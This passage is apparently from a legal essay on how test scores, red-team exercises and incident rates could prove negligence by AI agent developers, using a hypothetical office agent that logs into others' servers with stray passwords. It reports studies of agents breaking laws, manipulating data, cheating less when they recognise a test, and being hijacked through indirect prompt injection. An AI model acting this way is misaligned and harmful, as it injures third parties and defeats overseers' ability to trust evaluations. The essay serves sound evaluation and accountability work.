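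Most of these tests are deliberately unrealistic. A test with a temptation in every task produces violations quickly, but it can't show how often they would occur in an office where temptations are rare. Aithos warns that its rates do not carry over to real deployments. A reader of its follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, objected that the deployer in these scenarios was ordering the illegal act, so the agents had not broken the law on their own initiative. The follow-up had explicitly instructed the agents to obey EU law and given them the statutory text and examples of breaches, but average compliance rose only from 31 to 44 per cent.

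The objection is fair if the claim is about intrusions like the office agent's, where the business's instructions are lawful. It is weaker when agents have a duty to follow the law, because they must also refuse illegal orders. Conflicts between a legal department's standing rule and a manager's request are also fairly common in business.

Small changes in a test's setting can greatly change its results. In two nearly identical scenarios, Li and Fung's team asked models to analyse experimental data and report whether it met a statistical threshold. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 per cent of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5 per cent when preparing a grant renewal. A court should therefore prefer a test on the kind of work the agent was sold to do. It should also ask whether the developer tested the bare model or the finished product, since a permission check in the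 product would stop many intrusions that the model attempts.

Scoring is least subjective when a computer can check the answers. Lichkovski and colleagues compare the details of each action with a fixed list of lawful and unlawful choices. Aithos requires judgement, so it uses three AI judges, whose verdicts matched human reviewers' 96.7 per cent of the time. That level of agreement is good enough when half the runs are violations but not when violations are rare. In 300,000 tasks, the office agent would commit about three intrusions, but a judge that wrongly flagged one lawful task in 1,000 would add about 300 false alarms. The firm would do better to compare each login with a list of the accounts the business may use.

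A benchmark's answers can go out of date when a legislature amends a statute or a court reinterprets it. A score also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. In the tests with performance targets, GPT-5.1 broke the rules in 6.3 per cent of runs and its successor GPT-5.5 in 21.2 per cent. A developer that updates its agent every few weeks can't rely on last year's score, even if the new version is more capable in every other way.

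Leakage happens when test questions end up in the data developers use to train later models. Lichkovski and colleagues publish a sample of their questions and keep the rest private. Aithos publishes all its transcripts, so outsiders can check its verdicts, but developers may train future models on them. A court will want the test material to be public, while a regulator may prefer to keep it secret. Publishing the questions only after the test would serve both, but someone would have to keep writing new ones.

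### Training for the test

Even if no test questions leak, a developer can train its agent on similar ones. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) takes its title from the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It proposes a compliance test that changes its scenarios and examines each step of the agent's work as well as the result.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment that trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

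Two developers could therefore report the same score and have very different agents. If the office agent's maker had trained it on hundreds of exercises with stray passwords and then tested it on more of them, a perfect score would show mainly that the agent had learned the exercise. The supplier should ask for the training records as well as the score, and look for a test that the training team did not know about. The experiment involved older models and one family of dilemmas, so it doesn't show that practice on test cases is always useless. But a firm that has only trained its agent on its own test cases needs other evidence that what the agent learned carries over to other situations.

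### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an agent breaks the law with probability p on each task, independently of the other tasks. The chance that it completes n tasks without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians commonly take as the upper bound on the rate the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when p is small the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

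A clean record over 3,000 tasks therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. An agent that performs 10 million tasks a year could stay below that rate and still commit almost 10,000 intrusions. The office agent, whose true rate is 1 in 100,000, would average 0.03 intrusions per 3,000 tasks and so would pass about 97 per cent of the time. An agent with ten times that rate would still pass 74 per cent of the time.

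The 95 per cent level is a statistical convention, while a civil court asks only whether a fact is more likely than not. But even a 50 per cent bound would not be enough for the firm, because it would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 4,300, which allows up to about 2,300 intrusions a year.

The firm would need about 300,000 clean tasks to bring the 95 per cent bound down to 1 in 100,000. The agent performs that many in eleven days of ordinary work. The office agent would commit three intrusions on average in that many tasks and have only a 5 per cent chance of committing none.

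The court mainly needs to know whether the firm should have installed the permission check. The check is worth its cost if the agent would commit more than about one intrusion per 213,000 tasks without it. To prove that the rate is lower, the firm would need to run about 640,000 tasks without an intrusion. If it ran 300,000 and found three intrusions, the 95 per cent range for the true rate would run from about 1 in 480,000 to 1 in 34,000, so experts for both sides could say that the test was consistent with their case.

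The firm can avoid most of this expense by testing the situations in which intrusions happen. If, as supposed earlier, one task in 200 involves a login of uncertain legality and 0.2 per cent of those logins are intrusions, the office agent would commit six intrusions on average in 3,000 tests of such logins. Its chance of committing none would be about one in 400. A better agent that passed 3,200 of these tests without an intrusion would provide as much evidence as one that completed 640,000 ordinary tasks without one. This works only if the firm knows how often doubtful logins occur and has not overlooked another way the agent could intrude.

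The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but variations on one scenario are not. Lichkovski and colleagues expanded 60 handwritten requests into 600 and tried each one ten times. If every request counts as independent, the 95 per cent range for the model Qwen3 8B is 49.5 to 55.9 per cent lawful. When they allowed for similarity between requests, the range widened to 44.5 to 60.8 per cent.

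Claude Opus 4.7's clean record is also weaker evidence than its 80 runs suggest, because they cover only 40 scenarios. Li and Fung's team put the upper bound on its failure rate at 8.81 per cent, slightly above 3/40 (7.5 per cent) because they used a stricter convention. The model might therefore still fail in about one in eleven such scenarios, despite having no observed violations. The team states that its benchmark cannot certify an agent as safe or estimate how often the agent would cause incidents in use.

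### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and agents' work. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The question itself prompts models to think about tests, so the experiment shows what they can detect when asked, not how often they think about it while working.

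At least one recent model seems to cheat less when told that it is being tested. For the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, used one task and concerned cheating rather than crime, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

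In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, an AI judge concluded from the model's internal activity that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

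The direction of the effect is not obvious, because a model that recognizes a test may think nothing is at stake and behave worse than it would at work. The size of the effect also varies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The absence of such remarks is weak evidence about whether a model has recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models studied distinguished test prompts from real ones.

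Some evaluators now withhold a verdict when a model appears to recognise that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

For the office agent, a fivefold difference like Fable 5.2's would reverse the result of Hand's formula. The firm might measure one intrusion per 500,000 tasks and conclude that the permission check was not worth buying, when the rate in actual use was one per 100,000. A careful developer could run the same test with and without obvious signs that it is a test, and report both scores. If the scores are far apart, the firm can't rely on the better one. Close scores offer some reassurance, though the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

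### A minimum score before deployment

O'Keefe and colleagues favour requiring approval before government AI agents are released, and that approval would depend on a minimum score for following the law. They also imagine government agents that refuse to deal with any other agent unless it carries an ID showing that it has met such a standard.

A legislature would first have to choose the test. If the law required 90 per cent compliance, Claude Opus 4.7 would pass easily on performance targets but fail badly on LARA. The legislature could not rely on a general safety benchmark either, because Okamoto and colleagues found that standard alignment scores did not predict which models obeyed the purchasing rule.

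The authority would also have to choose how strict the test should be. If an agent had to complete 3,000 ordinary tasks without an intrusion, most agents that cause 1,000 intrusions a year would pass. If the requirement were 300,000 tasks, even an agent that causes only ten a year would fail about a quarter of the time. Retakes would make the shorter test easier still to pass. An agent that breaks into a system once in 1,000 tasks has a 5 per cent chance of passing it on one attempt, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. The authority would therefore need to count every attempt, including those by slightly different versions of the agent.

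A minimum score could still keep out the worst agents. Several models in these tests broke the rules in more than half of the runs, and detecting that does not take thousands of trials. A few hundred unpublished tasks, written by an independent body for the job in question, would be enough to reject an agent that regularly forges documents when asked. A minimum score would be worth having for the prison warden's agent, because the prisoner may have no remedy afterwards. The office agent's victims can at least sue, so the case for delaying its release is weaker. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a milder option for private developers, disclosure, which would give those victims the scores without making any single score decisive.

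Passing an official test should not be conclusive proof of reasonable care. If it were, a developer would have a strong incentive to train for the test but none to add a permission check that the test did not require.

### What a good score, a bad score and a missing test prove

A bad score is mainly evidence of what the developer knew. If the office agent used stray passwords in 20 of 100 tests and the firm saw the result before release, the firm can hardly call the intrusion unforeseeable. The score does not show that a fifth of real tasks will end in an intrusion. Nor does it prove breach, because the firm may have added a check or restricted the agent's access before release. A bad score that an outside group published after the intrusion is much weaker evidence of what the firm knew, although it may still show that a simple test would have found the fault.

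A good score shows that the developer looked for the problem and that a very high violation rate is unlikely. Its value as a defence depends on how the firm obtained it. The 3,000 clean tasks at the start of this section are consistent with the supplier's estimate of 100 intrusions a year, so they do not justify leaving out the permission check. A clean record over 3,200 doubtful logins would be a serious defence if the agent had not trained for the test and showed no sign of recognising it.

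A missing test shows that the developer had no test result to support a belief that the agent was safe, though it doesn't show how the agent behaves. Okamoto's findings suggest that good results on some other test are a poor substitute. The firm will argue, correctly, that an ordinary test of 3,000 tasks would almost certainly have found nothing. The supplier's expert should therefore describe a test of logins with stray passwords within reach, explain why a careful developer would have thought of it, and point out that the office agent would have had about one chance in 400 of passing.

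## Red-team results as evidence

Red-teamers deliberately try to make an agent misbehave and change their approach when it resists, whereas testers running an evaluation usually set every agent the same tasks. A red team might leave stray passwords within the office agent's reach, order it to break the law, or pose as an outsider trying to take control of it. If the team succeeds, the firm learns of a weakness that a customer or a criminal could also find.

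### How an exercise works

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises tests by outside experts. OpenAI decides which risks matter most, recruits experts in them, and chooses which version of the model they will attack. It gives them an interface and instructions, and asks them to record each finding, usually with the exact prompts, the model's response and a rating of the risk. Staff then compare the findings with the company's policies and may turn some of the attacks into an automated test.

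What red-team results can prove depends on which version of the system was tested. Tests of an early model without safeguards show what the model might do by itself, but they are poor evidence about the product customers receive. Even a version with safeguards may lack the monitoring the company adds at release. Testing the released product avoids this problem, but by then customers are already using it.

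The instructions given to red-teamers also affect the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 versions of five real sets of instructions, using an AI attacker to make 22,500 attacks on five models. The attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not, although other features of those instructions may explain part of the gap. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). A court that is given a success rate should therefore also ask for the instructions used in the test.

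### Why the success rate is not an incident rate

Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts to get the office agent to enter a system without authority, and 15 of them succeed. The success rate is 3 per cent. The supplier's lawyer might be tempted to apply that rate to all 10 million yearly tasks and announce 300,000 intrusions, but in most tasks nobody is attacking the agent. If someone attacks one task in 10,000, once each, the agent faces 1,000 attacks a year:

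10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.03 = 30 incidents

At $40,000 each, these 30 intrusions would add $1.2 million to the cost of the 100 that the agent commits without any attacker.

The red team measured only the 3 per cent. The frequency of attacks matters just as much and has to come from another source, such as the firm's logs. If attackers target only one task in a million, the agent will have about one such incident every three years.

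Attackers may also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 3 per cent chance of success, has about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If all 1,000 attackers were that persistent, they would cause about 780 incidents a year instead of 30.

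Real attempts are seldom independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will have a better than 78 per cent chance of success, and one who keeps repeating a failed trick will have a worse chance. If all 15 successes came from a single weakness in one kind of task, an attacker might fail at every other kind, so the court needs the list of successes as well as the total.

NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers* distinguishes whether testers can make an application fail from what people encounter in regular use. The slides come from a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of them, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. For breaking the application's own rules, a travel planner scored 3.87 under attack and 3.42 in ordinary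 use, a meal planner scored 4.24 and 2.50, and a guide to television series scored 5.40 and 3.26. The scores are not incident rates, and the tasks were harmless stand-ins for riskier ones. But the gap between attack and ordinary use varied so much that a court could not apply a standard discount to red-team results.

### Large public exercises

Two competitions run by the security company Gray Swan provide most of the public red-team data on agents. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in simulated jobs such as finance and customer support. The UK's AI Security Institute was a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that every model failed repeatedly and that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, some leading to unauthorised access to data or breaches of regulations.

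The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. With one attack per task, models broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of tasks, and with ten, most models broke them in nearly every task. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures reflect what a well-prepared attacker can do, not an average one.

The later competition concerned agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. The attackers knew more about each agent's work than a real attacker normally would, so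 the organisers describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to this kind of single-step attack, not as the frequency of real attacks.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark built on another competition, gives several success rates for that competition. The success rates in the two Gray Swan competitions also vary widely depending on what the analyst counts.

| Competition | Method of counting | Success rate |
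|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Per attempt | 3.4% |
| | Per user session | 12.7% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Per attempt | 3.2% |
| | Per attack submitted for judging | 12.8% |
| *Adaptive Adversaries* | As recorded in the competition | 23.2% |
| | After stricter checks and exclusions | 13.2% |

An expert witness could truthfully quote either figure in each pair. Gray Swan itself warns that an overall success rate doesn't fully describe a model's security.

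### Notice and failure to repair

A successful red-team attack is good evidence that the risk was foreseeable, because the testers anticipated it and carried it out. It also makes it harder for the firm to blame an outside attacker. Krook considers a developer who argues that a user "jailbroke" the model, meaning tricked it into ignoring its restrictions. The developer would have to identify the user, prove the jailbreak, and possibly show that it had sufficient safeguards. A firm would struggle to show that its safeguards were sufficient if its own red team had used the same trick a month earlier.

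Once the red team reports a successful attack, the supplier knows about the risk. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Toole v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (2000), in which a federal appeals court allowed a manufacturer's internal study of breast implants as evidence that it had notice of the danger. A red-team report could likewise be used to show that the supplier had notice, provided that the report isn't privileged.

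Findings about one company's model can put other companies on notice. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers told OpenAI how to extract training data from its model. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models with the same weakness. How far such knowledge spreads depends on whether the findings are published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that about 40 researchers at a US government exercise in October 2024 found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail, and that the government never released the results. A firm that took no part could fairly say it had not known about them, but the AI companies that worked with Dziemian's team could not say the same of attacks against their own models, because the organisers gave them the data.

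A serious flaw that red-teaming found and the firm never fixed is strong evidence of breach, and it may also prove recklessness. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), on what it means for a company to know something, treats running a system despite clear evidence that it is unreliable as reckless, and failing to build the means of discovering its flaws as merely negligent. The distinction matters to the supplier because American courts often reserve punitive damages for recklessness or worse.

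But the red-team finding has to concern the kind of harm that occurred. A report that the office agent will write insulting emails doesn't give the firm notice that the agent will enter other people's servers. And as with a bad test score, the firm may have dealt with the risk without changing the model.

### The defence that every system fails

All 22 models failed in the first Gray Swan competition, and all 13 failed in the second. A developer can therefore argue that a successful attack proves nothing about its care, because every available model fails if enough people attack it. This is a good answer to a claimant whose only evidence is a successful attack, because if that were enough to prove breach, releasing any agent would be negligent.

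But some models failed far more often than others. In the second competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker with 50 independent tries would have a 22 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate, and an almost 99 per cent chance at the higher one. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that the models "differed sharply" and that the more capable ones were not always safer.

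The comparison is imperfect because participants chose which models to attack, and some models could reason before answering while most could not. *Adaptive Adversaries* offers some support from a different set-up, in which testers replayed attacks that had first worked on other models. These succeeded in 4 of 150 trials against Anthropic's Opus, 11 of 150 against GPT-5.4 and 29 of 72 against Gemini, although the attacks were not the same for each model. A developer whose model is near the bottom of such a ranking can't rely on the fact that the top model also fails sometimes.

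A weakness in the model also doesn't have to make the product vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues point out that security engineers have long dealt with flaws that nobody can fully repair, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the insecurity of the protocol that directs traffic around the internet. Engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder, and add layers of defence in case one fails.

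A public contest in September 2025 suggests that layered defences help. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that about 98 per cent of the contest's 217 active players passed the introductory task, which had simple defences, but only about 34 per cent solved the last, which had several layers. Some players may have given up before the end. For the office agent, the obvious extra layer is the permission check, which still works even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

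Meta tried a version of this defence before a New Mexico jury in February 2026, in a case about child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026) quotes its lawyer as saying that harmful content gets past the company's safeguards and that Meta "disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone". The jury found against Meta that spring, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026).

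That case was about social media and what Meta had told its users, so it does not settle how the argument would work for an AI agent. The argument would be less useful to the office agent's maker anyway, because the maker could warn its customers that no agent is perfectly secure, but the supplier is not a customer and never agreed to take the risk.

Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) appeared a week after the trial opened. Its headline describes evidence that can help either side. A failed test shows that a product is dangerous, but it is also evidence of care if the firm then keeps the product off the market.

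### Comparing the repair, the delay and the remaining risk

Since some attacks will always succeed, the court should look at what the firm did after it received the report. If the firm blocked only the exact messages the red team used, repeating the same 500 attempts would produce a perfect score, but an attacker could get around the block by changing the wording. CAISI advises testers to keep adapting, because red-teaming can reveal new weaknesses after a developer has dealt with the known attacks.

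Suppose the firm instead stopped the agent from logging in to outside systems while it handled messages from strangers. A new red team, free to invent its own attacks, then succeeded in 3 of 500 attempts, or 0.6 per cent. At 1,000 attacks a year, expected incidents would fall from 30 to 6, saving other people $960,000. If the restriction cost $300,000 a year, including the value of the lawful tasks it blocked, reasonable care would require it.

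| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 15 of 500 | 3 of 500 |
| Incidents a year, at 1,000 single attacks | 30 | 6 |
| Expected yearly loss | $1.2m | $0.24m |
| Chance of success in 50 independent tries | 78% | 26% |

The court can also apply Hand's formula to the delay. Each month without the repair costs other people $80,000 on average. A firm is not careless just because it needs three months to build and test the repair. But if it could have prevented the same incidents in the meantime by switching off some of the logins, at a cost of $50,000 a month, the firm should have done that as soon as it understood the report.

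The repair would have prevented 24 of every 30 incidents caused by attackers. A victim attacked during an unreasonable delay in making the repair could therefore argue that the repair would more likely than not have prevented the loss.

After the repair, the remaining risk is about $240,000 a year, and the firm need not spend more than that to remove it. This figure is rough because it rests on only three successes. The 95 per cent range for the success rate is about 0.1 to 1.7 per cent, or 1 to 17 incidents a year. If a further precaution cost $200,000, experts could reasonably disagree about whether it was worth buying, and a jury should hesitate to call the firm careless for leaving it out.

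### Accountability in computer security

All of this depends on knowing who received the finding, when, and what they decided. Sinha and colleagues explain that in ordinary computer security, the red team and the organisation that hired it agree on "rules of engagement" before the test. These set out the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, the limits on what the team may do, and the timetable for repairs and publication. The team must demonstrate each weakness and make a fair case for how serious it is, and the organisation must work with the team on a repair. One of them also manages coordinated disclosure, warning the people affected and usually allowing time for a repair before publication.

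Sinha's team finds much less of this in AI. None of the 99 papers on AI red-teaming it examined reported a stage at which the parties agreed on such terms. The usage policies of leading AI companies often give no legal protection to outsiders who look for weaknesses in good faith. Published papers may understate what companies arrange in private, and the team is arguing for AI red-teaming to become part of its own field. Still, a dated list of findings, with a person responsible for each, would be far more useful to a court than a general assurance that the firm had tested its agent.

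Ahmad and colleagues concede that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for the risks it uncovers. OpenAI's red-teamers may rate a finding as high risk, but the rating has no fixed consequence unless someone has decided which ratings will delay a release. The office agent's maker could adopt a rule that any successful entry into another company's system blocks release until a new team has tested the repair. If the maker then released the agent without that test, the supplier could use the violation as evidence of negligence, much as prosecutors in the criminal case *Angelo Todesca* used the trucking company's own alarm policy against it.

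### What a clean report is worth

If the red team had made 500 attempts without success, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.6 per cent per attempt. An attacker with 50 independent tries could then have up to a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against attackers as good as those in the second Gray Swan competition, even Claude Opus 4.5 would have had only about an 8 per cent chance of resisting all 500 attempts. A report of no successful attacks on an ordinary office agent may therefore mean that the red team was weak.

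The effort behind a red-team report includes the team's skill as well as the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. They also found that successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of weaknesses. A team that stops because its budget has run out has not shown that no weaknesses remain.

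Coverage matters because people mostly find what they are looking for. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-team exercise can't certify that a system is free of harms not mentioned in its instructions. A red team that spent a month trying to make the office agent write offensive emails would have learned nothing about how it handles passwords. The team's report, like a test score, would also lose value each time the agent was updated, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge.

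Outside testers make a clean report more credible, but they are not always fully independent. The developer usually chooses them and decides what they may see. Ahmad and colleagues mention that early access to a model can give red-teamers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Early access could also make a tester reluctant to annoy the company that grants it. A court should ask who paid the team, who set the scope, and whether the team could publish its findings without permission.

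### When the developer never tested

Mukherjee and Chang think that failing to red-team rigorously would be "strong evidence of a breach". They note that leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would conduct internal and external testing of their models, which makes it hard for those companies to call the practice unusual. They also cite the rule in American products liability that a seller is treated as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a firm cannot plead ignorance because it chose not to test. A Texas statute goes further by giving developers a defence for some violations they find through testing.

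How much testing is reasonable depends on the time and money it takes. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exercises like OpenAI's take a lot of both, and that smaller organisations may not be able to run them on the same scale. But a modest exercise would have been enough to find a weakness as common as the one in the example. If an attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

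The supplier in the running example has a further difficulty, because nobody attacked the agent that entered its server. A red team that only imitated hackers could have missed this kind of intrusion, so the firm's failure to hire one might not have caused the loss. The supplier would have to show that a reasonable red team would also have tested whether the agent would use stray passwords it found during ordinary work, and that the firm would then have installed the permission check or something equally effective.

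## Incident rates as evidence

Once businesses are using the office agent, its maker can count intrusions instead of inferring the agent's behaviour from tests and staged attacks. The incident rate is the number of intrusions divided by the amount of use. For this agent, it is 100 intrusions in 10 million tasks, or 1.0 per 100,000.

That figure means little until the court knows what the firm counted as an incident, how it measured use, and what share of incidents it would have noticed. American courts already ask for similar information when a manufacturer claims a clean record. In *Forrest v. Beloit Corp.* (2005), a paper-mill worker sued a machine's maker over an accident. Two long-serving employees testified that they knew of no earlier accident on the machine, and the maker's lawyer told the jury that Forrest's was the only one anybody knew of in 36 years. But the maker had kept no records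 of accidents or complaints.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that a defendant relying on a clean record usually has to show how many units it sold and how much they were used, that the record concerns nearly identical products in similar circumstances, and that it would probably have heard of an accident. The court gave several reasons for caution. A witness who knows of no accidents hasn't proved that there were none, and a claimant can hardly find accidents the witness missed if the maker kept no records. A dangerous product may also not have hurt anyone yet. Finally, a clean record leaves out near misses, which can be good evidence of danger.

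### What to count and what to divide by

The maker of the office agent could count every attempt at unauthorised entry, only the successful ones, or only those that caused a loss. If three out of four stray passwords no longer work, the agent's 100 intrusions a year take 400 attempts. A court should want to see the failed attempts too, because an agent that tries a stranger's password and finds it has expired has the same fault as one that gets in.

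The firm must also decide whether an agent that uses one password on five servers has caused one incident or five. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, warns of a similar problem in crash statistics. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that compared its own rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make its cars look much worse than they were.

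The measure of use can change the result just as much. Suppose, as before, that 50,000 of the office agent's tasks involve a login of doubtful legality, so that 0.2 per cent of those logins end in an intrusion. A rival's agent also performs 10 million tasks a year, but most are bookkeeping and only 10,000 involve a doubtful login. If it commits 50 intrusions, its rate per task is half the office agent's, but its rate per doubtful login is 0.5 per cent, two and a half times as high. The rate per doubtful login is the better guide to how an agent behaves when it has the chance to break the law, and the rate per task to how much harm a typical customer's use will cause.

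### Intrusions that nobody notices

A car crash usually leaves damage that someone can see, but an agent can enter a server, copy a price list and leave without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent makes 100 such intrusions a year and the firm's monitoring catches 25 per cent of them. The firm will record 25. If it then improves its monitoring to catch 50 per cent, it will record 50, and the agent's record will look twice as bad even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

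The firm could even reduce the harm and still appear to get worse. If it cut the true number of intrusions to 80 and doubled its detection rate, its recorded total would rise from 25 to 40. A careless rival whose agent commits 200 intrusions and whose monitoring catches a tenth of them would report only 20. A court that compared the recorded totals would penalize the firm for detecting a larger share of its agent's intrusions.

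Poor detection can also lead a firm to the wrong decision about precautions. The permission check is worth its cost if the agent would otherwise commit at least 47 intrusions a year. A firm that saw 25 and assumed there were no others would omit the check. The firm could not reasonably make that assumption without some idea of how many intrusions its monitoring missed.

The firm can estimate its monitoring's detection rate by staging intrusions on servers it controls. If the monitoring flags 50 of 200, the rate is about 25 per cent, provided the staged intrusions resemble real ones. The firm can also compare two independent sources. Suppose the monitoring finds 50 intrusions, victims report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitoring caught half of the intrusions that victims reported, so if it caught half of all intrusions, the true total is about 100. This estimate will be too low if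 the intrusions that victims notice are also the easiest for the monitoring to catch.

### Chance and faulty updates

Even a perfectly accurate count varies from year to year by chance. If intrusions happen independently, a count of 100 gives a 95 per cent range of about 81 to 122 for the long-run yearly average, or 0.81 to 1.22 per 100,000 tasks. Waymo uses the same method, which relies on the Poisson distribution, a formula for counts of independent events.

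Independence is a reasonable assumption for human clerks, because one clerk's bad habit does not spread overnight to every other office. But a software update that makes the agent more likely to try passwords it finds may give every copy that fault on the same day. Suppose the year's 100 intrusions came from ten faulty updates that caused ten each. The firm has then seen ten independent events instead of 100, and the 95 per cent range widens to about 48 to 184 intrusions a year.

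An average can also hide a single bad week. Suppose one update caused 80 of the intrusions in a week before the firm withdrew it, and the other 20 were spread over the rest of the year. The agent broke into a system about once in 2,400 tasks that week and about once in 490,000 during the rest of the year. The permission check is worth buying if the firm should expect such an update every year, but not if it will never happen again, because 20 intrusions a year is well below the 47 needed to justify the cost.

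The supplier could instead argue that the firm released the update carelessly. If the firm had given the update to a tenth of its customers for the first week, the update would have caused about eight intrusions instead of 80. But at a detection rate of 25 per cent, the firm would have noticed only two of the eight on average, with about a one-in-seven chance of noticing none. A gradual release is a much better precaution when the firm can see what the new version does.

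### Diamantis's test

Some scholars would treat incident rates as more than evidence about precautions. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) would make a rate the test of negligence. An AI would be negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, doing the same kind of thing. Diamantis thinks that comparing AI only with people would set too low a standard, and that there are often too few AI systems to compare with each other.

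Suppose people doing the same office work cause 200 incidents in 10 million tasks, and all agents together cause 300 in 30 million.

| Who performs the tasks | Tasks | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 million | 200 | 2.0 |
| The office agent | 10 million | 100 | 1.0 |
| Other agents | 20 million | 200 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | 40 million | 500 | 1.25 |

The office agent's rate of 1.0 is below the combined rate of 1.25, so it passes. Including the agent in its own benchmark never changes the result, because an agent is below the average of a group that includes it exactly when it is below the average of the other members, which here is 1.33.

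The firm nevertheless fails the Hand formula, because it left out the permission check. The two results are consistent because Diamantis's test compares the agent's safety with the average of those who do the work now, and the Hand formula is for deciding whether the developer should have taken one more precaution. A legislature deciding whether businesses should be free to replace clerks with agents would learn more from Diamantis's test, while a court deciding whether the firm should have installed the check needs the Hand formula.

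An agent can also pass the Hand formula and fail Diamantis's test. If the office agent had every worthwhile precaution and still caused 150 incidents a year, its rate of 1.5 would be too high. The firm would have to pay for the harm even though it could have avoided the harm only by withdrawing the agent or restricting its use. Diamantis regards the incentive to do so as an advantage, because firms would release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others.

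The test does less to encourage the maker of a safe agent to make it safer. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis agreed that a firm would escape liability if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone but still had fewer accidents than the baseline. The office agent's maker would therefore owe nothing for 130 intrusions a year but the full $5.6 million for 140. Once safely below the threshold, it would gain nothing under the test by installing the permission check.

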